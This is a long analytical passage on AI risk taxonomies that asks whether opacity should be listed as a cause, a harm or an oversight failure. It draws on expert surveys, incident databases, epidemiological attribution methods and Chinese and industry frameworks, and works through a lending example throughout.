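Mixing causes with harms does not always lead experts to rate causes lower. Competitive dynamics is a cause, since a race between developers does not itself injure anyone, but its mean severity was 3.49, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Dangerous capabilities, defined as abilities that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, also scored 3.49. Experts gave governance failure, another cause, about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe under business as usual, slightly more than they gave false information.

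So this panel, at least, didn't underrate causes in general. Some experts ranked a cause higher because it was a cause. One chose competitive dynamics as a top concern on the grounds that they are "upstream to many of the risks in categories 3-7". Another wrote that systems of many interacting AI agents are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". One expert discounted opacity for the same reason that another put competitive dynamics near the top.

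Mixing causes and harms could also make a cause rank too high. Under the highest-level rule, a broad cause can take its score from the worst outcome it might contribute to, even if it contributes little. For example, a race between developers and a model's dangerous capabilities could both contribute to an engineered pandemic, so an expert could rate both by the same million deaths.

Opacity could score lower than competitive dynamics because the experts think it does less damage, which would be reasonable given how little explanations have improved decisions in most experiments. The definitions may also affect the scores. The definition of competitive dynamics ends with developers releasing unsafe and error-prone systems, which raters can easily imagine as a disaster. The definition of opacity ends with nobody being able to find and correct errors, so raters have to imagine for themselves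 what those errors would be.

A small change in how experts count consequences could change opacity's rank a lot, because the top five scores lie within 0.05 of one another. If one in ten experts raised their score for opacity by two levels because they started counting consequences they had previously left to other entries, its mean would rise by 0.2, four times the gap between first and fifth place. Opacity's exact rank therefore means little, though this doesn't show that it belongs in the top five.

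The scale hides other differences too. Each level covers losses roughly a hundred times larger than the one below, but the mean treats the levels as evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to do substantial damage scores 3 and costs at most $100 million. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic damage also scores 3, but its expected cost is at least $50 billion. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same mean, for example, although experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about five percentage points likelier. (The 95% confidence intervals, 12.0% to 21.6% and 16.9% to 26.4%, overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.)

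Different people also rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 163 claimed expertise in opacity, more than in any other subdomain, compared with 155 in governance failure, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm. So a lack of experts doesn't explain why opacity missed the top five. But Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. The 68 who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics may be more worried about it than the 163 are about opacity, since many of the 163 probably came across opacity while working on something else.

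The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert saw all 24 subdomains. It also suits causes better, since experts were asked which subdomains they were most concerned about "causing harm". But they could choose only three, so someone who sees opacity as part of misalignment may choose misalignment and leave opacity out. Rankings can also differ a lot between the two questions. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest this may reflect either how readily a risk comes to mind or worries that the rubric misses.

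Even a consistent severity ranking wouldn't tell an organisation where to spend its money. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk management standard ISO 31000, which advises putting effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm. If the lender followed this advice using the first manager's register, it would spend nothing on giving reasons, even though doing so would prevent half of the loss.

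Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts which risks are easiest to reduce, but comparing the study's two scenarios gives some indication. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons fell by slightly less than half. This might mean that experts consider races between developers easier to control. However, the researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined different ones.

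### Laws and incident records

Opacity gets more attention from lawmakers than its place in the survey suggests. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate how well about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, cover each subdomain. Lack of transparency was among the five subdomains covered by the most documents, along with security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness and loss of privacy. Power centralization, which ranked fourth for severity in the Delphi study, was among the five covered by the fewest.

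AGORA mostly contains American government documents, many of them federal proposals, so the result may not hold for other countries. The language model also tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only used governance language. This probably inflates the figure for opacity more than most, because transparency is also a remedy for other risks. For example, California's SB 53 has "Transparency" in its name, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and a language model could easily count such a law as addressing opacity.

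Lawmakers may also write about transparency because it is relatively easy to require. They can order a company to publish a document, and a court can tell whether it did. A rule against having too much power would be much harder to write. The MIT researchers likewise suggest that coverage may reflect how well a risk fits existing legal concepts and how far the policy debate about it has developed.

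Incident records show nearly the opposite. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did, and its *MIT* page sorts 988 incidents by the MIT taxonomy. As of July 2026, 261 of these were in domain 7, including 253 under lack of capability or robustness (7.3). If each incident has one label, at most eight incidents, or less than 1% of all 988, were under opacity (7.4) and three other subdomains combined.

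An automated system assigns these labels, so some are probably wrong. A bigger problem is that the database records events, while opacity is a condition. If a newspaper discovered the lender's 200 wrongful refusals, the incident's single label would probably be discrimination or lack of robustness, even though so many of the refusals stood because the reasons for them were missing.

Opacity can also keep incidents out of the database. People can only report incidents they notice, and an applicant who never learns why the lender refused her has nothing to report. The count for 7.4 could therefore be close to zero even if opacity had contributed to half of all incidents. The count of 115 for discrimination, by contrast, is at least a rough minimum for how often it has happened.

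Opacity is near the top of the list for lawmakers, somewhere below fifth place for experts, and almost absent from incident reports. These results measure what governments try to regulate, what specialists fear over the next five years, and what has already gone wrong in public. They could differ even if everyone judged perfectly, so the gaps between them aren't evidence of distortion. For example, a danger may cause few incidents because laws control it well, or deserve a law before it has caused any. All three results also use the MIT taxonomy, so comparing them can't show whether priorities would change if the list separated causes from harms.

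### What would test the claim?

The Delphi study's data are public, so an easy first step would be to sort the experts' comments on opacity by whether each expert counted its consequences or left them to other entries, and then compare the scores. If the first group scored opacity much higher, that would support the explanation that its score depends on where experts count the consequences. It wouldn't prove that explanation, because experts who are more worried about opacity may also be more inclined to count everything it leads to.

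An experiment would have to change only the instructions, so researchers could randomly assign experts to three groups that use the same definitions and rubric. The first would get the original instructions. The second would count every harm that an entry makes more likely, even if another entry covers it, and the third would count only harms that no other entry covers. If the first group scored competitive dynamics about as high as the second group did, but scored opacity about as low as the third did, experts given the original instructions would be counting harms differently for the two causes, which would distort the ranking. If opacity kept roughly the same place in all three groups, its rank would reflect what experts think of it.

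Such an experiment would need many experts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is a guess, comparing two groups of about 80 would reliably detect a difference of 0.35 on the five-point scale. Two groups of that size would need nearly all of the 163 people who claimed expertise in opacity. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 250 people in each group.

A test with a known right answer would also help, because a different ranking isn't necessarily a worse one. Researchers could give participants the lender's figures, a fixed budget, and a choice of measures with stated costs and effects. Half would use a register that lists opacity, thin data and wrongful refusals side by side. The other half would see the same items with each cause linked to the losses it leads to. The researchers could then add up what each half's choices would save, since the figures determine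 how much loss each measure prevents. If both halves saved about the same amount, people can probably allow for a mixed list without help. If the half with the linked register saved more, mixing causes and harms leads to worse decisions as well as different rankings.

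## Does listing opacity beside its consequences count the same harm twice?

Whether overlap between two items on a risk list matters depends on how people use the list. A developer who uses it as a checklist can go through "opacity" and "wrongful refusals" separately, and at worst she will think about the same loss twice. Someone who counts entries to see which risks are most important is more likely to go wrong, because a problem split into ten entries looks bigger than one left whole. Double counting in the strict sense happens only when someone adds up expected losses and gets a wrong total because two entries include the same loss.

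### The lender's register

The lender's wrongful refusals cost applicants €200,000, and giving reasons would avoid €100,000 of that. A register that lists both figures shows a total of €300,000 because it counts the €100,000 twice.

If the lender used this total to budget for compensation, it would set aside €100,000 too much. Comparisons between lenders would also be misleading, because a second lender that made the same mistakes and was just as silent, but left opacity off its register, would report a total one-third lower.

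Listing only causes could still count some harm twice, because causes overlap too. Suppose biased training data cause 120 of the 200 mistakes. Removing the bias alone would avoid €120,000, and giving reasons alone would avoid €100,000. Those savings add up to €220,000, which is more than the whole loss. If the lender did both, applicants would get half of the remaining 80 mistakes reversed, and the total saving would be €160,000.

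We can see where the extra money comes from if we sort the wrongful refusals by cause and by whether giving a reason would have led the lender to reverse them.

| Cause of the mistake | Reversed if the lender gave reasons | Not reversed even then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Something else | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Unbiased data alone would have prevented the losses of the 60 applicants in the first cell, and so would giving them a reason. Both savings therefore include their €60,000, so the €220,000 total counts it twice. Subtracting it once gives the correct total of €160,000.

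In the table, giving reasons works equally well against both kinds of mistake, which may not be true in practice. An applicant can easily spot a debt she has already repaid, but she may not realise that the model marks down everyone in her district. If giving reasons reversed all 80 of the other mistakes and only 20 of those caused by bias, the two measures together would save the full €200,000. If all 100 reversals were of mistakes caused by bias, giving reasons would add nothing once the bias was removed, and the combined saving would be only €120,000. The lender can't work out the combined saving from the separate ones unless it knows how much they overlap.

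The saving from giving reasons also depends on whether the lender has already corrected its biased data. It is €100,000 if the lender hasn't and €40,000 if it has. Both figures are correct, so the cost of opacity has no single value unless we specify what else stays the same.

### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists often face this problem, because most diseases have several causes. They measure the contribution of each risk factor by its population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of cases that would not have occurred without it:

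PAF = (cases now − cases without the factor) / cases now

This share is (200 − 100) / 200 = 0.5 for the lender's silence and (200 − 80) / 200 = 0.6 for biased data. Each wrongful refusal costs the same, so these are also shares of the money lost.

Researchers can rarely observe the same population without the risk factor, so they usually estimate the fraction from two other quantities. *Update of the fractions of cardiovascular diseases and mental disorders*, a study of working conditions in Europe, uses a standard formula:

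PAF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed to the factor, and RR is the relative risk, or how many times as likely the outcome is for exposed people as for unexposed people. The lender gives no applicant reasons, so p is 1. Without reasons, an applicant is twice as likely to have a wrongful refusal that nobody corrects, so RR is 2 and the formula gives 0.5, as before. If the lender already gave reasons to a random half of its applicants, p would be 0.5 and the fraction would fall to one-third. Then 150 wrongful refusals would remain uncorrected, and giving reasons to everyone would reverse 50 of them.

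The obvious reading of the result is correct only if the factor causes the outcome, and a simple comparison of secretive lenders with open ones wouldn't establish that.

The two fractions in the loan case, 0.5 and 0.6, add up to 1.1. Both are correct, because some cases occur only when several causes are present together. Removing any one of those causes would prevent the case, so each cause's fraction includes it in full. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease caused by a combination of smoking, inactivity and too little fruit and vegetables, which researchers would attribute to all three. This can be an advantage, according to the paper, because health authorities then have more than one way to prevent the disease. Likewise, the lender can help 60 of its applicants in either of two ways.

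Researchers can combine fractions by multiplying the shares that each measure would leave and subtracting the result from 1. For the lender, that gives 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.6) = 0.8, or €160,000 of the €200,000. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* combines dietary factors this way because a simple sum would be too high. Even this method can overestimate the total if the same people tend to have several bad habits. It works for the lender only if reasons are equally effective against both kinds of mistake.

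Some methods produce shares that do add up. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses "causal pies", in which each slice is a cause and a case occurs once all the slices are present. It gives a weight to each class of pie instead of to each cause, and the weights sum to 100%. In the loan case, bias and silence together would get 30%, bias without silence 30%, silence without bias 20%, and mistakes that involve neither 20%.

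*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) instead divides the combined fraction among the risk factors according to their order. If the lender credited the bias first, because it acts earlier, the bias would get €120,000 and the silence €40,000. In the opposite order, the silence would get €100,000 and the bias €60,000. Either order would give a register the correct total of €160,000. But the first version doesn't mean that giving reasons, and changing nothing else, would save only €40,000.

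### Separate accounts for diseases and risk factors

The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates how much health people lose and why, deals with overlap by counting the burden of diseases and injuries separately from the burden attributable to risk factors. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the main paper of its 2023 edition, reports both. The study measures lost health in disability-adjusted life years, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live with illness or disability.

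The account of diseases and injuries assigns every death and every lost year to exactly one cause. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, gives the example of 100 people who die with both HIV and tuberculosis. The account assigns all 100 deaths to HIV, so its figures for separate diseases add up to the number of people who died.

Analysts still have to avoid counting a group of diseases alongside the diseases it contains. *Nonfatal Burden of Disease and Risk-Attributable Burden in Romania, 1990 to 2023* left out five categories, including total cancers, because keeping them would "count the same cases twice in any ranking".

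The account of risk factors records how much smaller the burden would be if people's exposure to each factor were at the lowest-risk level. This account includes high blood pressure, for example, while the other includes the strokes it causes. *Burden trends and disparities of metabolic risk-attributable peripheral arterial disease in China* warns that the fractions for different risk factors can add up to more than 100%, because one person may have several.

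When the study's researchers combine several risk factors into one figure, they adjust for the overlap. *Global, regional, and national burden of disorders affecting the nervous system, 1990–2021* allows for factors that act through one another, but not for factors that strengthen one another. Opacity could well act through other risk factors. If the lender's analysts never find the bias because they can't read the model, making it readable might also remove the bias, and opacity's share would then include much of the loss from biased data.

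The lender could keep its register in the same way. The account of losses would show €200,000 for wrongful refusals, to which the lender could add other losses, such as the cost of a data leak. The account of risk factors would show that giving reasons would avoid €100,000 of losses, removing the bias would avoid €120,000, and doing both would avoid €160,000. Nobody would add these three figures to each other or to the total in the first account.

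Wang mainly warns against using the first account alone. She criticises the "fair-share principle", which holds that each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. If all 100 deaths count as HIV deaths, funders who follow the principle will give them no weight when considering research into better antibiotics for tuberculosis. Wang also argues that the principle steers money towards biomedical research, because diseases account for the whole total and leave no share for causes further back, such as smoking and poor education.

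Wang uses research on helping people to stop smoking to illustrate another difficulty with dividing money by disease. The funds for lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease might all pay for it, or each might leave it to the others. Work on opacity could be neglected in the same way at an organisation with one team for discrimination and another for technical errors. Giving applicants reasons would help both teams, but perhaps neither would want to pay for it.

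Wang suggests publishing alternative versions of the study, including one in which smoking and education share the 100% with diseases. She accepts that nobody has settled how to divide the total among them, and that any answer would depend on people's values. An account of risk factors doesn't need such a division, but it helps only if whoever sets the budget reads it.

An equivalent account for AI would be much harder to complete. *Global burden of type 2 diabetes attributable to secondhand smoke* used only pairs of risk factors and outcomes backed by convincing or probable evidence, and estimated people's exposure in each place and year. Most experiments on opacity concern misplaced trust rather than how many wrongful refusals stand because applicants get no reasons. The least risky level of opacity is also unclear. For the lender, it might mean giving a true reason for every refusal. For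 a large language model that nobody fully understands, researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

### When adding is correct

Adding a line for opacity is correct if it covers a different loss. Suppose that being refused without a reason is itself a harm, valued at €10 for each of the 3,000 refused applicants. This adds €30,000, bringing the total to €230,000. It doesn't count the same harm twice, because even if the lender compensated all 200 wrongly refused applicants for the €1,000 each had lost, the 3,000 would still not know why it had refused them.

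Opacity would then belong in both accounts, in the first as a €30,000 loss and in the second as a risk factor that allows €100,000 of other losses to persist. Giving reasons would save €130,000 in total.

The two amounts are hard to keep separate. If the lender asked applicants how much they would pay to learn why they were refused, many would include the value of being able to appeal, and the register already counts the money they could recover that way. To find what knowing the reason is worth by itself, the lender would have to ask people who knew that their refusal was correct and that nothing they learned could change a later application.

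The lender should also count the €30,000 only once, however many entries it uses for opacity. IBM's atlas has ten such entries, and one missing letter could fall under several of them. Someone who thinks the lender's silence wrongs applicants without making them worse off would leave the total at €200,000 and record the breach of duty elsewhere.

### Do AI frameworks add losses?

The MIT repository has no figures for likelihood or severity, so it doesn't add up losses. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use its 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, where overlap isn't a problem. The coders also put each entry in only one subdomain, so it is counted once.

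The same risk can still have several entries. The 1,725 entries include both categories and subcategories, so a heading such as "Privacy risks" and a particular kind of leak listed under it can each have an entry. The Romanian analysis removed this kind of overlap. A risk also gets a new entry whenever another document repeats it, and extra entries when an author splits it into narrower risks.

Splitting a risk into many entries can greatly change the counts. Opacity and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, each make up 3% of the entries. But opacity appears in 30% of the documents and multi-agent risks in only 7%, so a few documents must have split multi-agent risks into many parts. The share of documents is therefore a better guide to how widely authors recognise a risk. If the coders put all ten of IBM's opacity entries in the opacity category, IBM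 alone would account for about a fifth to a quarter of that category.

Slattery and colleagues also recommend using their taxonomies to "inform resource allocation decisions". A manager who allocated money according to the number of entries, which the paper doesn't propose, would favor the risks that authors had split most finely.

The Delphi study collected probabilities, which are easier to add by mistake. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from this that at least one catastrophe is likely, because they didn't ask experts for that probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated.

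Eighteen chances of 10% add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the 18 were independent, and 10% if they were all the same event under different names. The actual chance could be far from either figure, but the categories overlap to some extent. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. An expert who thought that better understanding of the model would have prevented the attack could also put it under opacity.

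Tools that score AI risks don't necessarily add them either. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that most frameworks offer no concrete way to use data to measure real harms. Their own tool takes incidents that people have already labelled and ranks types of harm using the order of severity levels, without giving each level a numerical value, so it doesn't treat two moderate harms as equal to one severe harm. It also counts only negative effects that have occurred, so an opaque model would enter the ranking through the losses it led to. Vei and colleagues mention another method that comes closer to adding, because it weighs a system's business value against the fines it might attract. A company using that method would have to avoid entering the same fine under both "no explanation" and "poor oversight".

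The MIT repository, the Delphi study and *AI Harmonics* therefore don't double count losses in the strict sense. Double counting is more likely in a company's own risk register, where managers assign a monetary value to each entry and want a total. They may also add up the entries without noticing when they follow ISO 31000's advice to spend in proportion to expected harm, because that requires a total.

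If the lender split a €30,000 budget in proportion to the losses in its register, with €200,000 listed for wrongful refusals and €100,000 for opacity, it would spend €20,000 on the first and €10,000 on the second. If it deleted the line for opacity, it would assign the whole budget to wrongful refusals, but could still spend some or all of it on giving reasons. Deleting the line corrects the total, but to choose between measures the lender still needs to know what each one costs and how much loss it would prevent.

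## Does the classification change which mitigations follow?

There is little point in arguing about the three classifications if they all lead to the same measures. Pricing the measures in the loan case shows where they differ. Suppose the lender spends €15 per refusal on sending a true reason and handling any appeal. For €30,000, it could also test its model by lending to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, and use the results to correct the biased data behind 120 of its 200 mistakes. The last column of the table adds the €10 that an unexplained refusal might cost each applicant if opacity is a harm in itself.

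| Measure | Cost | Losses avoided | Losses avoided, counting €10 per unexplained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for all 3,000 refusals | €45,000 | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Testing and corrected data | €30,000 | €120,000 | €121,200 |
| Reasons for the 2,880 refusals left after testing | €43,200 | €40,000 | €68,800 |

A manager who considers opacity a risk factor wants the cheapest way to reduce the losses from wrongful refusals. She tests the model first, because testing costs less than sending letters and saves more. After testing, 80 wrongful refusals remain. Letters would get 40 of them reversed, but would cost €3,200 more than they saved, so she doesn't send any.

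A manager who considers the silence a harm in itself would send the letters as well. After testing, 2,880 people still don't know why the lender refused them, and improving the model further won't change that. Letters about new refusals don't help people the lender has already turned down, so she may also want to write to last year's applicants, apologise, and compensate those who lost money through a mistake.

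If the lender's silence is an oversight failure, the lender had a duty to explain and must now send the letters, even if they cost €50 each. Somebody must also find out who let the duty lapse, put a named person in charge of it, keep records that a reviewer can check, and give an auditor access. A regulator might impose a fine. But none of this corrects the biased data, so a lender with perfect records could still wrongly refuse people.

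How much the classification matters depends on the price of a letter. Once the lender has corrected its data, letters pay for themselves as a way of reducing losses if they cost less than about €14 each. If silence is also a €10 harm, the limit is about €24. Below €14, the lender should send letters on any of the three views. Above €24, only a duty would justify them. (Someone who thinks that silence wrongs applicants without harming them would say that the lender has such a duty even if no law imposes it.)

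### Where the measures help or hinder each other

Some measures make sense under every classification. If the lender records the main reason for each refusal when it makes the decision, it can send that reason to the applicant. Its analysts can count which reasons recur in refusals that the lender later reverses, and an auditor can compare the letters with the records. All three uses depend on the recorded reason being true.

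Letters and testing complement each other, because applicants notice errors in their own files and testing can reveal a bias against a whole district. Correcting the data also helps people who would never have appealed.

In other respects the measures compete, and not only for money. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios*, give four causes of poor interpretability in finance: complex algorithms, hidden bias in the data, a mismatch between modellers' aims and what regulators want explained, and explanations that stop being valid when the model changes. Because of the last cause, a lender that keeps retraining its model to reduce mistakes also has to keep checking its explanations. Otherwise it may tell an applicant to pay off a debt that the new model ignores.

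Penalties can also discourage record-keeping. A lender that expects a fine for every fault in its files has a reason to record less. A regulator that wants honest records therefore has to penalize a missing record at least as severely as the fault it would have revealed.

Someone who calls opacity a risk factor can still support more than the least demanding mitigation. Zhang and colleagues call it a risk source and discuss its causes separately from its harms, which they group under financial stability, social inclusion, legal regulation and technical security. They propose better-engineered models, data governance, audits, common standards and rules on liability. One would expect several of the same remedies from someone who considers opacity an oversight failure.

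Finance also has examples of explanation being treated as record-keeping. FINOS (2025), a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a framework whose first version covered 30 AI risks and their mitigations. The framework's *Table 2* indexes the documents a supervisor might want to see, and it lists "Documentation of Explainability of AI Outputs" near the records of incidents and of oversight over the system's life. A lender could complete that document without writing to any applicant.

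### China's pairs of risks and countermeasures

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) pairs each risk it lists with measures to address it, so it gives one official view of what to do about opacity. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise from its use, and lists "risks of explainability" first among the inherent risks of models and algorithms. TC260 explains that the complex workings of deep learning make outputs unpredictable and untraceable, so if something goes wrong, people struggle to correct it quickly or work out who is accountable.

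By the tests used here, that describes a risk factor that also obstructs oversight. The measures TC260 matches with it are mostly technical.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Keep improving explainability and predictability, with clear explanations of a system's structure, reasoning and output |
| Unreliable output | The same, plus secure development standards |
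| Bias and discrimination | Secure development standards, to remove security flaws and discriminatory tendencies |
| Defects and backdoors | Disclose how systems work, what they can do and their risks; label outputs; protect platforms that host many models |

The countermeasure for opacity does little more than restate the risk as a goal. Systems are hard to explain, so people should make them easier to explain. TC260's guidelines for developers recommend regular safety tests, but the table doesn't list them as another way to limit the damage from opacity.

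TC260's table also omits discrimination from the risks that explainability can reduce, though it includes unreliable output. A lender could well discover that its data is biased because an analyst was able to read the model, or because enough applicants from one district compared their letters. If the lender followed the table row by row, it would spend money on explainability for its own sake and might overlook how explanations could help reduce discrimination.

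Other pairings are odder. TC260 matches disclosure and labelling with the risk that attackers exploit defects and backdoors. It says elsewhere that people may be misled when AI output isn't clearly labelled, but the technical measure it gives for that risk is protection against tampering. Labelling appears only in a column of broader governance measures that apply to every risk from using AI. Listing a measure beside a risk doesn't show that the measure works, or even that anyone thought hard about the connection.

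For models, the governance column contains recommendations for research on explainability and a system for responsible development. TC260 comes closest to recommending a letter for the refused applicant in its guidelines for companies that provide AI services, which are separate from both columns. It says these companies should "prepare explanatory plans when AI decisions exert significant impact".

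TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the document covers nearly thirty risks, and its core is matching specific risks with technical countermeasures. The new version still treats explainability as an engineering task. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists it among the technical measures, along with adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them), watermarks and kill switches.

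Some countermeasures in version 2.0 also restate the problem. TC260 warns that flaws in open-source models can spread to products built on them, and responds that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open-source models unsatisfying.

Version 2.0 added five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. These grades may matter more to a lender than where opacity is listed. A system's grade depends on where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The same unreadable network could therefore need strict measures at a national bank and light ones in a music app, although opacity is the same kind of risk in both.

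TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, still presents classified risks first, then technical responses, then governance measures. It also has a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

None of this binds companies directly, but parts of it can quickly become binding standards. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 drafted a plan for standards to implement version 1.0 within four months of its release, and that some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. A standard on explainability would be harder to write, because it would have to specify how much explanation is enough.

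### When transparency is itself a mitigation

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a companion taxonomy from the MIT group behind the risk repository, sorts 831 measures from 13 documents into four classes: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. The transparency class includes documentation, disclosure of risks, incident reports, access for outsiders, and ways for users to get redress.

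A lender that gives no reasons for its decisions therefore lacks a transparency measure under the mitigation taxonomy, and the risk taxonomy lists the same gap as a risk, "lack of transparency or interpretability". Governance also appears in both, as a class of mitigations in one and as the risk "governance failure" in the other. Anyone who accepts the maxim that a missing control is not a risk would remove both entries from the risk taxonomy.

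Testing is different because the mitigation taxonomy has a category for testing and auditing, but the risk taxonomy has none for a lack of testing. It lists only the possible consequences, such as unreliable performance. Someone who finds opacity in the list of risks and looks for a matching name in the list of mitigations will arrive at transparency. In the loan case, that would lead the lender to choose letters, although testing would save €20,000 more and cost €15,000 less.

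The match is also incomplete because the measures in the transparency class mostly share information that somebody already has or can easily obtain, while the risk entry also covers models that nobody can interpret.

### How Eticas separates risks from mechanisms

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, objects to mixed lists because an auditor has to decide what to measure, how to detect it and what to recommend. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, the company complains that most taxonomies put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" next to each other, so the auditor can't tell which is which. It criticizes the MIT repository for this too, though it accepts that a review of other people's lists will inevitably be mixed.

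Eticas's own taxonomy has 70 risks in 10 categories. Each entry is meant to name a harm in general terms, with a separate field for its "mechanisms", the particular ways the harm shows up. The company compares this to medicine, which distinguishes diseases from symptoms and treatments.

Its main example is a chatbot that leaks personal data. Either somebody enters the data and the model later reveals them to someone else, or the model repeats data it memorised in training. Eticas tests the two separately. Its worst severity rating starts at leaks in 60% of trials for data that somebody entered, but at 30% for memorised data, because people whose data were in the training set did not know they were exposed.

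Eticas applied the method to published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed the data when asked without examples. It did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model giving such data away, and in 84% after three. Eticas grades by the worst result, so it gave the model an E, the lowest grade. The average, 45%, would have hidden how few examples it took to get the model to reveal the data.

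The same approach could work for the lender's opacity. Giving no reason and giving a false one would be two mechanisms, each with its own test. An auditor could check for missing reasons by sending in requests and counting the replies. She could check for false ones by changing the fact cited in a letter, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes. She might set a stricter threshold for false reasons, since an applicant who gets one may stop looking for the real mistake. The lender should start writing letters if it gives no reasons, and repair or withdraw its explanation tool if it gives false ones.

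Eticas has not yet shown this for opacity. The company has defined tests for bias, privacy, reliability, security and governance, but not for transparency. It has run the whole procedure only on examples from privacy and bias.

More surprisingly, "Transparency and Explainability" remains one of the taxonomy's ten top-level categories of risk. The definition covers AI systems that "operate without adequate explanation", which limits people's understanding and accountability. By the company's own rule, the category should be a harm, but the definition, much like MIT's, gives a condition and two consequences without describing anyone losing anything. Eticas does put records and audit trails under governance, so its taxonomy at least distinguishes a model that nobody explains from a company that keeps no records.

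Auditors need different methods to check explanations than to check fairness, and Eticas draws its category boundaries where the test methods change. This supports keeping opacity as a separate category for testing, but it doesn't make opacity the same kind of thing as discrimination.

The word "mechanism" also has a different meaning in this taxonomy, where it refers to a form that a harm takes rather than a step that leads to it. For discrimination, the mechanisms include worse service for some groups and an unequal distribution of jobs and credit. Eticas leaves causes such as unrepresentative data to the auditor's recommendations, so they belong in neither field. The taxonomy therefore helps an auditor detect a harm but doesn't record its cause.

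Even people who set out to separate the categories can classify the same thing inconsistently. In one passage, Eticas classes "unrepresentative training data" as a cause and "dataset bias" as a mechanism, though both phrases can describe the same dataset.

The distinctions again become less clear when Eticas matches its categories to other frameworks. Its transparency category has close matches in 12 of the 18 frameworks, including a legal right (Article 86 of the AI Act), a control (the part of ISO/IEC 42001 on informing interested parties), an OECD principle and the MIT risk. The company says it avoids calling a risk and a control equivalent because one is a harm and the other is an activity. The label "close match" is consistent with this, but the mapping still presents these different kinds of item side by side.

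### Drawing the links

A catalogue can list risk sources, harms and measures separately, as the one by Gipiškis and colleagues does, without showing which source leads to which harm. Some methods also record these links.

Engineers in the oil and chemical industries often use a bow-tie diagram. An unwanted event goes in the middle, with lines running in from its causes on the left and out to its consequences on the right. They draw barriers across the lines to show what could stop a cause from producing the event, or the event from doing damage. In the loan case, the event is a wrongful refusal. Biased data are a cause, the €1,000 loss is a consequence, testing is a barrier on the left, and an appeal is a barrier on the right.

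Opacity fits well in this diagram as a "degradation factor", which is what many bow-ties call a condition that weakens a barrier. The lender's silence weakens appeals, which stop 100 of the 200 losses when the lender gives reasons and none when it doesn't. Opacity doesn't belong at either end of the diagram, because it doesn't cause the refusal and, on the risk-factor view, it isn't the loss.

The same opacity can weaken several barriers against harm, and each needs its own remedy. Applicants need letters that explain decisions well enough for them to appeal. Analysts need a model they can read, or tools for examining one they can't. Auditors need access to the model, which can be confidential. Anyone drawing a diagram of these barriers has to specify who lacks understanding at each one.

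A diagram can also show when safeguards depend on the same thing. Suppose a loan officer's review and an applicant's appeal would each miss half of the 200 wrongful refusals. A risk manager who multiplied the two failure rates would expect 50 to get past both, which is correct if the safeguards fail independently. But if both require knowing the reason for a refusal and nobody knows it, neither safeguard works and all 200 refusals stand.

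Pathway models add probabilities to such links. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Wisakanto and colleagues borrow a method from nuclear engineering and other high-risk industries. Analysts start from a system's features, trace how those features could lead to harm in society, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The lender could use such a model to compare expected losses with and without letters. But few of the numbers needed to do this for opacity have been measured.

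Linked data do something similar in a form that computers can read. Each item gets a permanent web address, and each link specifies how two items are related. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis published in 2022, has separate types for risk sources, risks, consequences, impacts and controls, based on the ISO risk standards and the proposed AI Act. AIRO could represent the lender's silence as a source of the risk that a mistake goes uncorrected, and the letters as a control.

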